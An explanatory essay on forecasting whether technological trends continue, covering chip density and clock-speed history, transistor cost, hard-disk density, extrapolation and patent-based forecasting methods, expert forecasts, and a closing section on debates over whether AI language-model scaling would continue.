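TSMC, Samsung and Intel all began producing 2-nanometre-class chips in 2025. These names no longer correspond to any physical dimension on the chip. On TSMC's 3-nanometre chips, the finest wires are about 23 nanometres apart from centre to centre, a half-pitch of about 11.5 nanometres. The 2-nanometre-class chips use nanosheet transistors, in which the gate completely surrounds the channel.

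The gain from each generation has shrunk. TSMC began making 5-nanometre chips in volume in 2020. By its own figures, a chip with a typical mix of circuits became about 1.3 times as dense in the 3-nanometre generation, and at least 1.15 times as dense again in the 2-nanometre generation that followed in late 2025. The combined gain is about 1.5 times in five and a half years, whereas doubling every two years would have given nearly seven times. Logic circuits gained somewhat more than the average, while memory cells hardly shrank.

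The largest products have kept up better, because designers now join several chips in one package. Nvidia's A100 processor had 54 billion transistors in 2020, on one chip about as large as a lithography machine can print. Its Rubin processor of 2026 has 336 billion on two such chips. The number of transistors therefore doubled every 2.3 years per package but every 3.7 years per chip. Whether Moore's law has continued depends on which of these two measures one uses.

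The next candidate is high-aperture EUV, which raises the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55. IEEE's *The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2022), the successor to the ITRS, lists the technique's main challenges in a table. One is that the new lenses expose only half the area at a time, which is awkward for companies that want very large chips. Intel received the first machine at the end of 2023 and plans to use the technique in its 14A process. TSMC said in 2025 that its A14 process, due in 2028, would not need it. TSMC is extending the use of existing EUV machines with repeated patterning, much as the industry did with 193-nanometre light, so a forecaster should be cautious about any date for widespread use of the new machines.

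### Did the roadmap cause the trend?

The glossary of the 1999 ITRS acknowledges that some people have called Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy. If they are right, the record of chips is weak evidence about trends that have no roadmap. The roadmap's organisers did mean to influence the pace. They wrote in 2001 that they based the headline targets partly on business strategy, to counter the working groups' tendency to be conservative.

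The trend began long before the first roadmap, though. According to the foreword to the 2005 ITRS, transistor density had quadrupled with each three-year generation since the mid-1970s. The pace quickened to a generation every two to two and a half years in the late 1990s. The ITRS update of 2000 reported that the cycle was running at least a year ahead of the 1997 roadmap. Companies may have been trying to beat the published dates. The 2005 foreword instead attributes the faster pace to memory chips, which were growing too large to be economical, so companies needed smaller features sooner.

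The roadmap could coordinate suppliers. A new lithography machine is useless without resists and masks, and no supplier wants to develop them years before its customers are ready. With a shared date, hundreds of suppliers knew when to be ready. Kyu thinks the roadmaps helped in this way and by avoiding duplicated research, but points out that they included no plans for carrying out the research and no market analysis. Companies still decided for themselves what to fund, and Intel went against a published plan when it decided to skip 157-nanometre light.

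Later, setting ambitious targets was not enough to keep memory cells shrinking at the same pace. Their area halved about every two and a half years between the 2001 and 2013 editions. Between 2013 and 2017 it shrank at a rate that would halve it in nearly five years, and in 2017 the experts planned for about the same rate until 2033. They had sped up their targets in 2007 and 2009, but the targets proved too ambitious, and from 2011 the experts had to slow them down again.

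## Choosing the right trend: processor speed, transistor cost and disk storage

For decades, denser chips were also faster and cheaper per transistor, and people used "Moore's law" loosely for all three trends. Processor speed stopped rising quickly around 2005, but density kept growing fairly steadily for more than another decade. The same companies funded work on both, and many of the same candidate techniques were supposed to improve both.

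### Why smaller transistors used to be faster

A processor works in steps timed by a clock, and its clock frequency is the number of steps per second. Faster transistors allow a higher frequency, but each switch uses energy and produces heat that has to be removed from the chip.

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what would happen if engineers shrank every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor k. The transistors would switch k times as fast, and k² times as many would fit in the same area. The energy of one switch is proportional to the transistor's capacitance, meaning the charge it takes per volt, multiplied by the square of the voltage. It would therefore fall by k³. Power per unit of area would not change:

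k² transistors × k times the frequency × 1/k³ of the energy = 1

According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), k was typically 1.4 per generation. The same formulas show what happens if the voltage can't fall:

| Change per generation, k = 1.4 | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
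| Clock frequency | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Energy per switch | 0.36 times | 0.71 times |
| Power per unit of area | unchanged | 2.0 times |

If the voltage is fixed, the heat from each square millimetre doubles every generation. The heat still rises by 40 percent if designers keep the clock speed constant.

### The voltage that stopped falling

A transistor switches on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold. Below the threshold some current still leaks through, and the leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. At room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts multiplies the leakage by about ten, even in an ideal transistor. The 60-millivolt figure depends on temperature, so shrinking the transistor doesn't improve it.

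The supply voltage has to stay well above the threshold, or the transistor switches slowly. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues found in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that from the mid-1990s, processor makers kept the supply voltage at about ten volts per micrometre of feature size, down to the 130-nanometre generation. After that, the voltage barely fell. At the old ratio, 22-nanometre chips would have run on about 0.2 volts, but they needed four or five times that. *Getting Gigascale Chips* (2003) reported that leakage was already approaching half of total power, the practical limit beyond which lowering the voltage makes no sense.

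Designers had also raised clock frequencies faster than transistor speed improved, by dividing each instruction into more, shorter steps. Horowitz and colleagues found that this was part of the reason power density had risen 30-fold even as voltage fell. By the early 2000s, neither method could provide much more improvement. Power had become the binding constraint, the limit that stops a trend if nothing else changes.

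Nobody needed hindsight to see this. Dennard and colleagues had noted in 1974 that not every voltage could shrink.

### Clock speeds, projected and actual

In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, Gelsinger (2001), then an Intel executive, recalled that the company had predicted in 1989 that processors would run at over 250 megahertz in 2000. The Pentium 4 came out that year at 1.5 gigahertz. Gelsinger took this as a reason to be bold, and predicted a billion transistors and 20 to 30 gigahertz for 2010. The transistor forecast was right, but the clock forecast was at least five times too high for desktop chips.

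In the same paper, Gelsinger warned that power would rule out "business as usual" and proposed putting several processors on one chip. He still extrapolated the trend in processor speed that power was about to stop. Around the same time, Intel was promising 10-gigahertz processors with 400 million transistors, according to AnandTech's *Facts from Intel*. Its processors passed 400 million transistors in 2007, but they ran at about 3 gigahertz.

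Intel gave up pursuing higher clock speeds in 2004. In May it cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to the Pentium 4. An early sample reportedly had a power rating of 150 watts at 2.8 gigahertz, compared with 84 watts for the existing chip at the same speed, according to TechSpot. Later that year Intel also cancelled a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4, and its chief executive, Craig Barrett, apologised for the cancellation to an audience of 4,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Larger cache to keep Pentium 4 competitive until arrival of dual-cores*.

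The industry roadmap took longer to adjust. Kahng (2002) reproduces the clock speed table from the 2001 edition, which projected 11.5 gigahertz for 2010. ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2005) raised that figure to 15.1, a year after Intel's cancellations. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2007 Edition Executive Summary* (2007) cut the projected long-run growth rate from 17 to 8 percent a year, and the rate was down to 4 percent by ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2013 Edition Executive Summary* (2013).

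| Clock frequency in gigahertz | 2005 | 2010 | 2013 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gelsinger, 2001 | | 20–30 | | |
| ITRS, 2001 edition | 5.2 | 11.5 | 19.3 | |
| ITRS, 2005 edition | 5.2 | 15.1 | 23.0 | 73.1 |
| ITRS, 2007 edition | | 5.9 | 7.3 | 12.4 |
| ITRS, 2013 edition | | | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| Fastest Intel desktop chips | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 5.3 |

From 2010 on, the last row gives the speed one processor core can reach for short periods. The roadmap figures are for the fastest local circuits on a chip, which can run faster than the chip's advertised clock speed, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. IBM also sold a 5.2-gigahertz mainframe processor in 2010. But neither fact comes close to explaining the fourteenfold gap in 2020.

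Kahng, in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap*, explains why the experts kept projecting frequency growth. Product frequencies were already visibly flattening in 2007, but the design group felt that a model with no growth would stall innovation that other kinds of chips needed. To keep projected power flat, the group had to assume that circuits would switch 5 percent less often each year, a reduction Kahng calls "magic". The clock figures were therefore partly targets for suppliers and would have misled a forecaster who read them as predictions.

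### Candidates that worked without saving the trend

In 2001 the industry had a good list of ways to improve the transistor, and Robert Doering of Texas Instruments described several at a symposium recorded in the National Academies' *Productivity Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*. Intel had built an experimental transistor whose gate insulator was less than three atomic layers thick, which let electrons tunnel through it. Materials with a higher "k" (an electrical property, unrelated to Dennard's k) could be thicker and do the same job, but nobody knew whether they would be reliable enough.

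Nearly the whole list succeeded. The gains below are approximate and come from the companies that introduced each technique:

| Candidate | How it helps | In processors from | Gain in speed or current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon-on-insulator | An insulating layer reduces the charge each switch must move | About 2000 | 20–35% |
| Strained silicon | Stretching or squeezing the crystal lets charge move faster | 2003 | 10–20% |
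| High-k insulator | A thicker layer stops leakage through the gate | 2007 | About 20% |
| Finned transistor | The gate controls the channel from three sides | 2012 | 18% at 1 volt, 37% at 0.7 volts |
| New channel materials | Charge moves faster than in silicon | Only silicon–germanium so far | |

A forecaster who had given each of these techniques an even chance in 2001 would have been too pessimistic about them and still wrong about clock speed. Gelsinger reports that frequency had risen 50-fold in a decade, doubling about every 21 months. If the gains from the first four rows had multiplied in full, they would have come to a little over one doubling, or about two years of the old trend, and those techniques took twelve years to arrive. Chip makers also used much of the gain to reduce power instead of raising speed.

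The required gain was far out of reach because none of the techniques removed the obstacle. A high-k insulator stops leakage through the gate, but not between the two ends of a switched-off transistor. Fins bring a transistor closer to the ideal 60 thousandths of a volt, but not below it. The National Research Council warned that many devices proposed to replace the silicon transistor also work by controlling the flow of electrons over a thermal barrier, so they would meet power limits of their own. Transistors that work by tunnelling could in principle avoid the limit, but no mainstream processor uses them.

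*International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2015 Edition More Moore* (ITRS, 2015) describes the techniques of the previous decade as compensation for what transistors lost as supply voltages fell. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) had already reworked the scaling rules for a constant supply voltage.

### More processors instead of faster ones

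Chip makers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Power rises with the clock frequency and the square of the voltage. If a designer lowers both by 20 percent, a core uses 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about half, of its former power. Two such cores do 1.6 times the work of the original core at about the same power.

A second reason was the rule, cited by Gelsinger and named after Fred Pollack, also of Intel, that a single processor's performance grows only as the square root of its area. Doubling a core's area gives about 1.4 times the performance, while two cores can give nearly twice if the work can be divided between them.

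Many tasks can't be split entirely among cores. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores will make it more than ten times as fast. According to the National Research Council, the performance of single processors grew by more than 50 percent a year for 16 years before slowing. By the late 2010s it was growing by a few percent a year. The total work a chip could do kept rising quickly, and AMD was selling server processors with 192 cores by 2024.

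The council also expected multicore chips to reach their own power limit within a few years. It put the limit for air cooling at about 130 watts, but the 192-core chips use up to 500 watts. Unlike transistor leakage, this limit depended partly on how much customers would pay for cooling, and they turned out to be willing to pay for larger heat sinks and later for liquid cooling.

So one trend ended and two related ones continued at different rates. A 2001 forecast that "computers will keep getting faster" was right for graphics and scientific simulation but largely wrong for programs that run one step after another.

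### Transistor cost

The roadmap's planners treated a 29 percent annual fall in transistor cost, which halves the cost every two years, as the industry's economic driver. In 2007 they projected that rate to 2022. In a 2001 talk, Doering used a slower projection of 18 percent a year from an earlier edition of the roadmap.

Cost per transistor falls when transistor density rises faster than the price of a finished wafer. In the early 2010s, consultants began to argue that the decline had stopped at the 28-nanometre generation, because repeated patterning made later wafers so expensive. Intel disagreed and showed investors charts in which its cost per transistor kept falling through 14 nanometres. The charts gave only relative figures, so outsiders couldn't check them.

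Later estimates mostly support the pessimists. In 2020 analysts at Georgetown University estimated that a 5-nanometre wafer from TSMC cost about $17,000, compared with $9,300 for a 7-nanometre one. The price was 1.8 times as high, and TSMC reported that logic density was also 1.8 times as high. By these numbers a logic transistor cost about the same in both generations.

The dispute is hard to settle because manufacturers don't publish what they charge each customer. Comparing two processes on the same date also exaggerates the increase in cost, since the factory has already paid off more of the older machines. And part of the increase in wafer prices is profit, since TSMC's gross margin rose from under 50 percent in 2019 to about 60 percent by 2025.

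The trend in transistor cost looks worse in 2026. According to press reports, a 2-nanometre wafer costs around $30,000 and a 3-nanometre wafer around $20,000. TSMC's 2-nanometre process fits at least 1.15 times as many transistors into the same area, so each transistor could cost up to 30 percent more. Customers still buy the newer chips because their transistors use less power. For a company that pays for electricity and cooling, the cost of a computation may keep falling even after transistors stop getting cheaper.

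### Memory cells that stopped shrinking

Processors keep the data they are using in on-chip memory cells of six transistors each. These cells take up a large part of many chips. In 2013 the roadmap's experts planned for the cell's area to halve every three years, from 0.096 square micrometres that year to 0.024 in 2019 and 0.006 in 2025.

TSMC kept close to that plan for several years. Its cell measured about 0.027 square micrometres in the 7-nanometre generation of 2018 and 0.021 in the 5-nanometre generation of 2020. The main 3-nanometre process kept the 0.021 cell, and the 2-nanometre process of 2025 reduced it to about 0.0175, nearly three times the planned size. The area halved in less than three years before 2020, then fell by about 17 percent over the next five.

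Extreme ultraviolet lithography went into mass production just before the shrinking of memory cells slowed. It could print finer patterns, but a memory cell also has to hold its data reliably, and tiny differences between its six transistors matter more as they shrink. Designers now make some of the memory on a separate chip, using an older, cheaper process, and stack it on the processor. This adds memory without making the cells smaller.

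### Hard disks

Hard disks are an example from another industry. A disk stores each bit as the direction of magnetisation of a patch of tiny grains. Denser storage needs smaller grains, but if they are too small, ordinary heat can flip their magnetisation. A magnetically harder material resists this, but the recording head is too weak to write on it.

By 2010 the industry had three well-known candidates for getting around the problem. Heat-assisted recording warms a spot with a laser for about a nanosecond so the head can write on a material that is harder to magnetize. Microwave-assisted recording uses a high-frequency magnetic field to help the head write. Bit-patterned recording puts each bit on its own manufactured island, which can be larger than a grain.

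The capacity of a single platter is a rough measure of density, because the platters in desktop and server drives have stayed about the same size. The largest drives have developed as follows:

| Year | Capacity per platter | Platters | Capacity per drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 15 gigabytes | 5 | 75 gigabytes |
| 2010 | 750 gigabytes | 4 | 3 terabytes |
| 2020 | 2 terabytes | 9 | 18 terabytes |
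| 2025 | 3 terabytes | 10 | 30 terabytes |

Capacity per platter grew by about 48 percent a year in the first decade and 10 percent a year in the second. All three candidate techniques were in development throughout the slowdown.

One of these techniques, heat-assisted recording, did work. Seagate demonstrated it at a terabit per square inch in 2012 and expected to sell drives later that decade. Seagate sent drives to selected customers in 2020, began large-scale shipments to data-centre companies in 2024, and put 30-terabyte models on general sale in July 2025. Toshiba has sold drives with a form of microwave assistance since 2021, but nobody sells bit-patterned disks.

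Heat-assisted recording has not brought back the old trend. If capacity per platter had kept growing by 48 percent a year after 2010, a platter would have held about 180 terabytes by 2024. The first mass-market heat-assisted drives held three terabytes per platter. One technique was never likely to close a 60-fold gap, which had grown every year that heat-assisted recording was late.

Flash memory replaced disks in laptops and then in most desktop computers, and the number of hard disks sold each year fell by about four-fifths between 2010 and 2024. This gave the three remaining manufacturers much less reason to improve disks quickly. A forecaster therefore needed to count flash as a candidate technique when predicting the price of storage, but as a threat when predicting disk density.

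### Fixing the measure before counting candidates

These cases suggest writing down the quantity, its unit, the required rate and the date before listing techniques. "Chips will keep improving" could mean transistors per square millimetre, gigahertz, dollars per transistor or work per watt. Each needs its own list, because a technique that helps one may do nothing for another. Finer lithography shrinks transistors but doesn't lower the threshold voltage, so in 2001 it belonged on the list for density but not the one for clock speed.

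Forecasters often switch to a different quantity after a forecast fails, and sometimes nobody notices. Disk makers could point out that capacity per drive was still growing by about 20 percent a year after 2010, twice as fast as capacity per platter, because they were fitting more platters into each drive. The roadmap's experts also widened what they meant by scaling. By 2010, Allan was presenting "equivalent scaling" alongside the ordinary shrinking of dimensions in the roadmap's technology trends, with a paper on "More than Moore" to follow. In the 2013 edition, the experts described the shrinking era as the first of three, followed by equivalent scaling and then "3D Power Scaling", which relies on stacking layers of transistors.

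A change of measure can be reasonable. Most people who buy a computer want it to do their work quickly and cheaply, and clock speed mattered only as a means to that. Kurzweil framed his forecast in terms of computing power from the start, so the end of clock scaling did not refute it. A forecaster who changes measures should still record the old forecast as a failure, then check whether anyone tracked the new quantity before the miss and how fast it had been growing. Work per chip passes that check fairly well. Capacity per drive passes only if the buyer doesn't mind paying for the extra platters.

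Almost any forecast can look good if the measure is chosen afterwards. Suppose a technology has five plausible measures, each with an independent 50 percent chance of staying on its trend for ten years. The chance that at least one does is 97 percent, by the same formula that applies to a list of candidate techniques. A forecaster who names one of the five in advance has a 50 percent chance of being right.

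## Comparing the list with other predictors

The simplest alternative to forecasting from a list of candidates is to extend the past trend. Once forecasters have fixed the quantity, the rate and the date, they can do this without examining any candidates, so the list is useful only if it improves on that forecast. The past trend already includes the effect of techniques from earlier lists. Chip density, for example, rose for decades partly because chip makers always had new techniques in the laboratory, so a list of the usual length is no reason to expect a faster rate than usual.

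### Extrapolating from past costs

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned this kind of extrapolation into a forecast with measured errors. They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift, so each year it changes by a fixed amount (the drift) plus a random shock, whose typical size is the volatility. If the price jumps this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher price. The more common method, which fits a straight line to the whole history and assumes that the price will return to it, gave less accurate forecasts.

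To forecast τ years ahead, they average the yearly changes over the last m years and extend that average. The forecast goes wrong for two reasons. Shocks pile up, and the estimated drift is always slightly off, which matters more the further ahead one looks. The average squared error is roughly proportional to

τ + τ²/m

where the first term comes from the shocks and the second from the drift. With five years of past changes, the typical error is about 3.2 times as large at 20 years as at five. With 33 years of past changes it is 2.4 times as large.

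Farmer and Lafond collected 66 cost series, for products from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. For every possible past date, they made forecasts from the previous five years of changes and compared them with what happened. This gave 6,391 forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as its simplest version implies. This is probably because years of fast progress tend to follow one another, and correcting for this made the formula fit well. Beyond about 11 years, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

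Their worked example is solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, after the price had fallen about 10 percent a year for 33 years with a volatility of 15 percent. The middle forecast for 2023 is 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 10), or $0.30. With the correction, the price should be between $0.07 and $1.29 with 95 percent probability. In 2023, most panels outside the United States sold for roughly $0.13 to $0.25, which is within that range but below the middle forecast.

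The benchmark for any list is the forecast from the same figures, which is an even chance that the price falls at least as fast as before over ten years and about a 75 percent chance that it falls at least half as fast. Suppose solar power has a long list of candidates. If long lists have been twice as common among trends that continued as among trends that stalled, the odds rise from 3:1 to 6:1, and the probability rises from 75 to 86 percent. If long lists have been equally common in both groups, the probability stays at 75 percent.

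In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six formulas for predicting costs across 62 technologies. Wright's law, which predicts costs from cumulative production, performed best, though Farmer and Lafond describe it as roughly tied with simple extrapolation over time. Neither formula uses information about candidate techniques.

The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) warns that extrapolation works badly when the forces behind a trend change. Processor clock speed is a good test. It rose 50-fold in a decade, to 1.5 gigahertz in 2000. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also more volatile, and their fitted line gives a volatility of about 0.32 for one improving at that rate. Their formula, which they tested only on costs, gives a median forecast of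 75 gigahertz for 2010 and about a 6 percent chance of 3.9 gigahertz or less, the speed Intel actually reached. An engineer who understood leakage would have put that chance much higher, while a forecaster relying on the list of new transistor techniques would have put it lower.

Trends can also break by speeding up. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 paper on the cost of space launches, found that around 2010, costs began falling by more with each doubling of payload. If payload keeps growing at its recent 13.3 percent a year, the paper's central forecast is that the cost will fall from about $3,800 per kilogram now to $300 in 2040. A list of candidate techniques might not have predicted this break. Reusable rockets were on everybody's list in 2010, but they had been on it since before the Space Shuttle, which was partly reusable and never made launches cheap.

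### Counting patents

Nobody counts the candidate techniques for every technology, so the nearest available measure of how many things people are trying is the number of patents in a field. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, tested whether technologies with more patents improve faster. They measured how fast 28 technologies had improved in a quantity that matters to buyers, such as watts per dollar for solar panels. That quantity doubled about every 22 years for the slowest technology and about every 13 months for the fastest. They then gathered the US patents for each technology from 1976 to mid-2013, which ranged from 154 to 149,491 per technology, and compared ten features of the patents with the rates of improvement.

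The simple count of patents had a correlation of 0.33 with the rate of improvement, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If the two were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about 9 percent of the time. Benson and Magee had expected a link and called the result surprising. A link is still possible, because with only 28 technologies the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.63.

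Other features predicted the rate of improvement much better. Its correlation was 0.76 with the average number of citations that a technology's patents received within three years, and 0.72 with the average date of the older patents they cited. When Benson and Magee repeatedly split the technologies into random halves, the correlation for early citations barely varied, while the correlation for the plain count varied nearly three times as much. Fast-improving technologies are evidently those whose inventors build quickly on recent work, whether or not there are many inventions.

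Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, looked for a more reliable measure and settled on centrality. A patent is central if many of the citation chains that link other patents run through it. They averaged the centrality of the earlier patents that a technology's patents cite, and this explained 64 percent of the variation in improvement rates across 30 technologies. Single estimates can still be far off. Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, give observed and estimated rates side by side, which convert to these doubling times:

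| Technology and measure | Observed doubling time (years) | Estimated from patents (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Processors, transistors per chip | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Hard disks, data per volume | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Computers, calculations per second | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Genome sequencing, bases per dollar | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Solar panels, watts per dollar | 7.3 | 4.3 |
| Batteries, energy per kilogram | 9.9 | 5.7 |

For 21 of the 30 technologies the estimate was within a factor of two of the observed rate.

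Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, used patent centrality to estimate improvement rates for 1,757 technologies that cover nearly the whole US patent system. The number of patents in a technology explained only about 2 percent of the variation in its estimated rate. This is weaker evidence against a link than it looks, because the centrality measure already adjusts for the size of patent classes, which would hide part of any link between patent numbers and the estimated rates.

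All of this work compares technologies with one another, so it doesn't show whether a particular trend is more likely to continue when more people are trying to extend it. Patent counts also mix replacements for the incumbent technology with small improvements to it. But the work is consistent with the drug records, where the number of candidates grew much faster than approvals and genetic support was a better predictor of success.

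### Experts and models

Experts know the candidate techniques, including those still in the laboratory. If the list helped much in predicting costs, their forecasts should beat extrapolations of past prices. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tests this for six energy technologies. It compares forecasts from formal expert surveys, and forecasts modelled from past costs or cumulative production, with actual costs in 2019.

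The models predicted costs better than the experts did. Their ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their middle forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from one of the institutes involved. Both methods overestimated costs for five of the six. Meng and colleagues think that policies and market forces sped up the whole energy sector at once. If so, the six technologies provide fewer than six independent tests. No forecast covered more than ten years, and the researchers warn against concluding that models are better than experts in general.

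Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts that underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three for several decades. The experts in Meng's comparison may also have known a lot about the candidates but weighed them badly, so their poor scores don't prove that the candidates were uninformative.

Many published cost projections are still too high, especially for solar panels and batteries, according to *Clean technology cost projections*, a dataset published in October 2025. Other researchers have looked for questions that experts answer better. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much customisation they need. The forecaster then looks up how fast costs fell for technologies with similar ratings. In a 2024 test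 on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the test covered only three technologies and their costs were already public.

A forecaster who uses a model instead of a list of candidate techniques still has to make judgements. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) studied electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water. Even with the same assumed learning rate, its projections differed materially depending on whether learning was assumed to pass freely between designs and countries.

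### Cases chosen in hindsight

Most of what people believe about long lists comes from case histories that writers chose after seeing how they ended. Writers often cite the atomic bomb because it worked and Alzheimer's drugs because so many failed. Fewer people remember the supersonic airliners that Boeing and Lockheed designed in the 1960s, when faster passenger jets seemed the obvious next step. Airliners today cruise at about the same speed as they did then.

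Historians' choice of which trends to write about can distort the apparent success rate. Suppose 100 trends had long lists of candidate techniques and 50 of them continued. If historians write about 20 of the 50 that continued and only five of the 50 that stopped, the published cases show an 80 percent success rate instead of 50 percent. Interest in spectacular failures would lower the figure, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

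The evidence also lacks a comparison group of trends without long lists. People draw up lists when they are worried about the incumbent technology or when a lot of money is at stake. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the price of American milk fell by about 2 percent a year for nearly 80 years, and people seldom publish lists of candidates for trends like that. If trends with short lists continue just as often, even an 80 percent success rate among trends with long lists would not be evidence that a long list predicts continuation.

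Statistical studies have a milder version of the problem. Farmer and Lafond dropped the 13 technologies that had not clearly improved over their whole record, including nuclear power, whose cost rose by about 13 percent a year. A forecaster at the time would not have known which ones to drop. Farmer and Lafond report that their basic results don't depend on which series they include, but forecast errors for a technology picked in advance could still be somewhat larger than those they found.

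The National Research Council describes a partial remedy proposed by the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong. An administrator defines the problem and asks at least five experts to list as many past analogies as they can, without judging how similar they are. The experts then rate each case's similarity to the problem and note how it ended, and the administrator applies a rule fixed beforehand, such as adopting the outcome of the closest match. This stops anyone from choosing cases to suit the conclusion, but the experts can still list only cases that people have remembered.

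### The study that would settle it

In a proper test, researchers would choose a set of trends without regard to their outcomes or fame. For each trend and several past dates, they would rebuild the list of candidates from documents published by that date, including short or empty lists. They would decide in advance what counts as a candidate, how to group candidates that share an assumption, and what rate counts as the trend continuing. Ideally, the people compiling the lists would not know the outcomes. The researchers would then forecast each trend from its past data alone, forecast it again with the length of the list added, and check whether the second forecast was more accurate.

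The test would need many cases. If 50 percent of trends with short lists continue and 70 percent of those with long lists do, researchers would need about 90 independent trends in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. That is far more than Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies. If the rates were 30 and 70 percent, researchers would need only about 21 trends in each group.

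Nobody appears to have compared lists of candidate techniques with other predictors of whether a trend will continue. Farmer and Lafond scored forecasts made from past dates but had no lists, and Meng and colleagues scored experts' forecasts without recording which candidates the experts had in mind. The chip industry's roadmaps are dated lists with known outcomes, but they cover only one industry. Even checking forecasts against outcomes is uncommon. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, searched three decades of work on trend extrapolation and read 327 articles in full. Only 25 met their standards, which included testing the forecasts on data held back from the fitting. In health care, *Past speculations of the future*, a 2016 review, found that forecasters mainly consulted experts and often used no other method. The reviewers had not yet checked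 whether the predictions came true.

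## Checking past claims that AI scaling would continue

Past forecasts about AI scaling allow a partial check on the argument from many candidates, because some forecasters named their candidates on a known date. *Will scaling work?* (2023), by Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, is one of the clearest. It presents a debate between two invented characters, a believer and a sceptic, about whether models would keep improving as developers trained them with more computing power and data. Three years later, there is evidence of how most of the techniques in the debate have performed.

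### How language models improve

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, a program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions on an enormous body of text. The loss measures how bad the predictions are. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. The loss on a test text, also known as log-perplexity, is the average over all its tokens. A loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40 percent, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47 percent.

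In 2020 Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and several colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in computing power, data and the number of parameters. The podcast CoRecursive reproduces their plots. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by about the same percentage, so each further cut of that size takes ten times as much computing power as the last. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI company Magic, reports that its recent models' loss on private code fell from 0.246 bits per byte to 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 as computing power rose roughly tenfold at each step. The first two steps fit the pattern, cutting the loss by 9 or 10 percent, but the last cut it by only 4 percent.

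Developers have other ways to improve a model. They can train it on synthetic data, which is text that a model has written. After pretraining, they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. They can also increase test-time compute, the computing power a model uses to answer a question, for example by having it write out a long chain of reasoning first.

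### The debate of December 2023

Patel's sceptic thought that developers would run out of good text in 2024. The argument started from an estimate that training an AI able to write a scientific paper would take 10³⁵ arithmetic operations. Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter per token, and researchers at DeepMind had found in 2022 that it was most efficient with about 20 tokens per parameter. Together these figures imply a model with about 3 × 10¹⁶ parameters, trained on 6 × 10¹⁷ tokens of text. The sceptic estimated that only a hundred-thousandth of that text, about 6 trillion tokens, was available.

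The sceptic accepted that several techniques would help. Developers could train on images and video, reuse the same text several times, use curriculum learning (choosing the order in which a model sees its training material) and find algorithms that learn more from each token. But these were one-off gains, and the gap was a factor of 100,000.

The believer's longer list included synthetic data, self-play (in which a model learns from its own attempts), feedback from other AI models, training on written-out reasoning, and better chips. To save computing power, developers could use the mixture-of-experts design, which runs only part of the network for each token, and a faster way of computing attention, the operation that lets a model draw on earlier tokens. They could also spend more. The believer estimated that they could scale up GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, another 10,000-fold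 before the cost reached one percent of world GDP.

Patel reported that almost all the researchers he talked to at the big laboratories were confident that self-play would work. When he asked why, they said there was a great deal of easy progress left to make but they couldn't give specifics. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told Patel on the podcast that there were many sources of data and many ways to generate it, and guessed that data would "not be a blocker". Both arguments relied on there being many candidates but didn't list them, so nobody outside the laboratories could group them by assumption or estimate a hit rate. The sceptic also pointed out that the people offering reassurance had a financial interest in scaling.

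The sceptic also objected that reinforcement learning was good at bringing out abilities a model already had, but that nobody had shown how to use it to raise the underlying ability. If that was right, self-play and related techniques would all fail together, and a new architecture was very unlikely to compensate.

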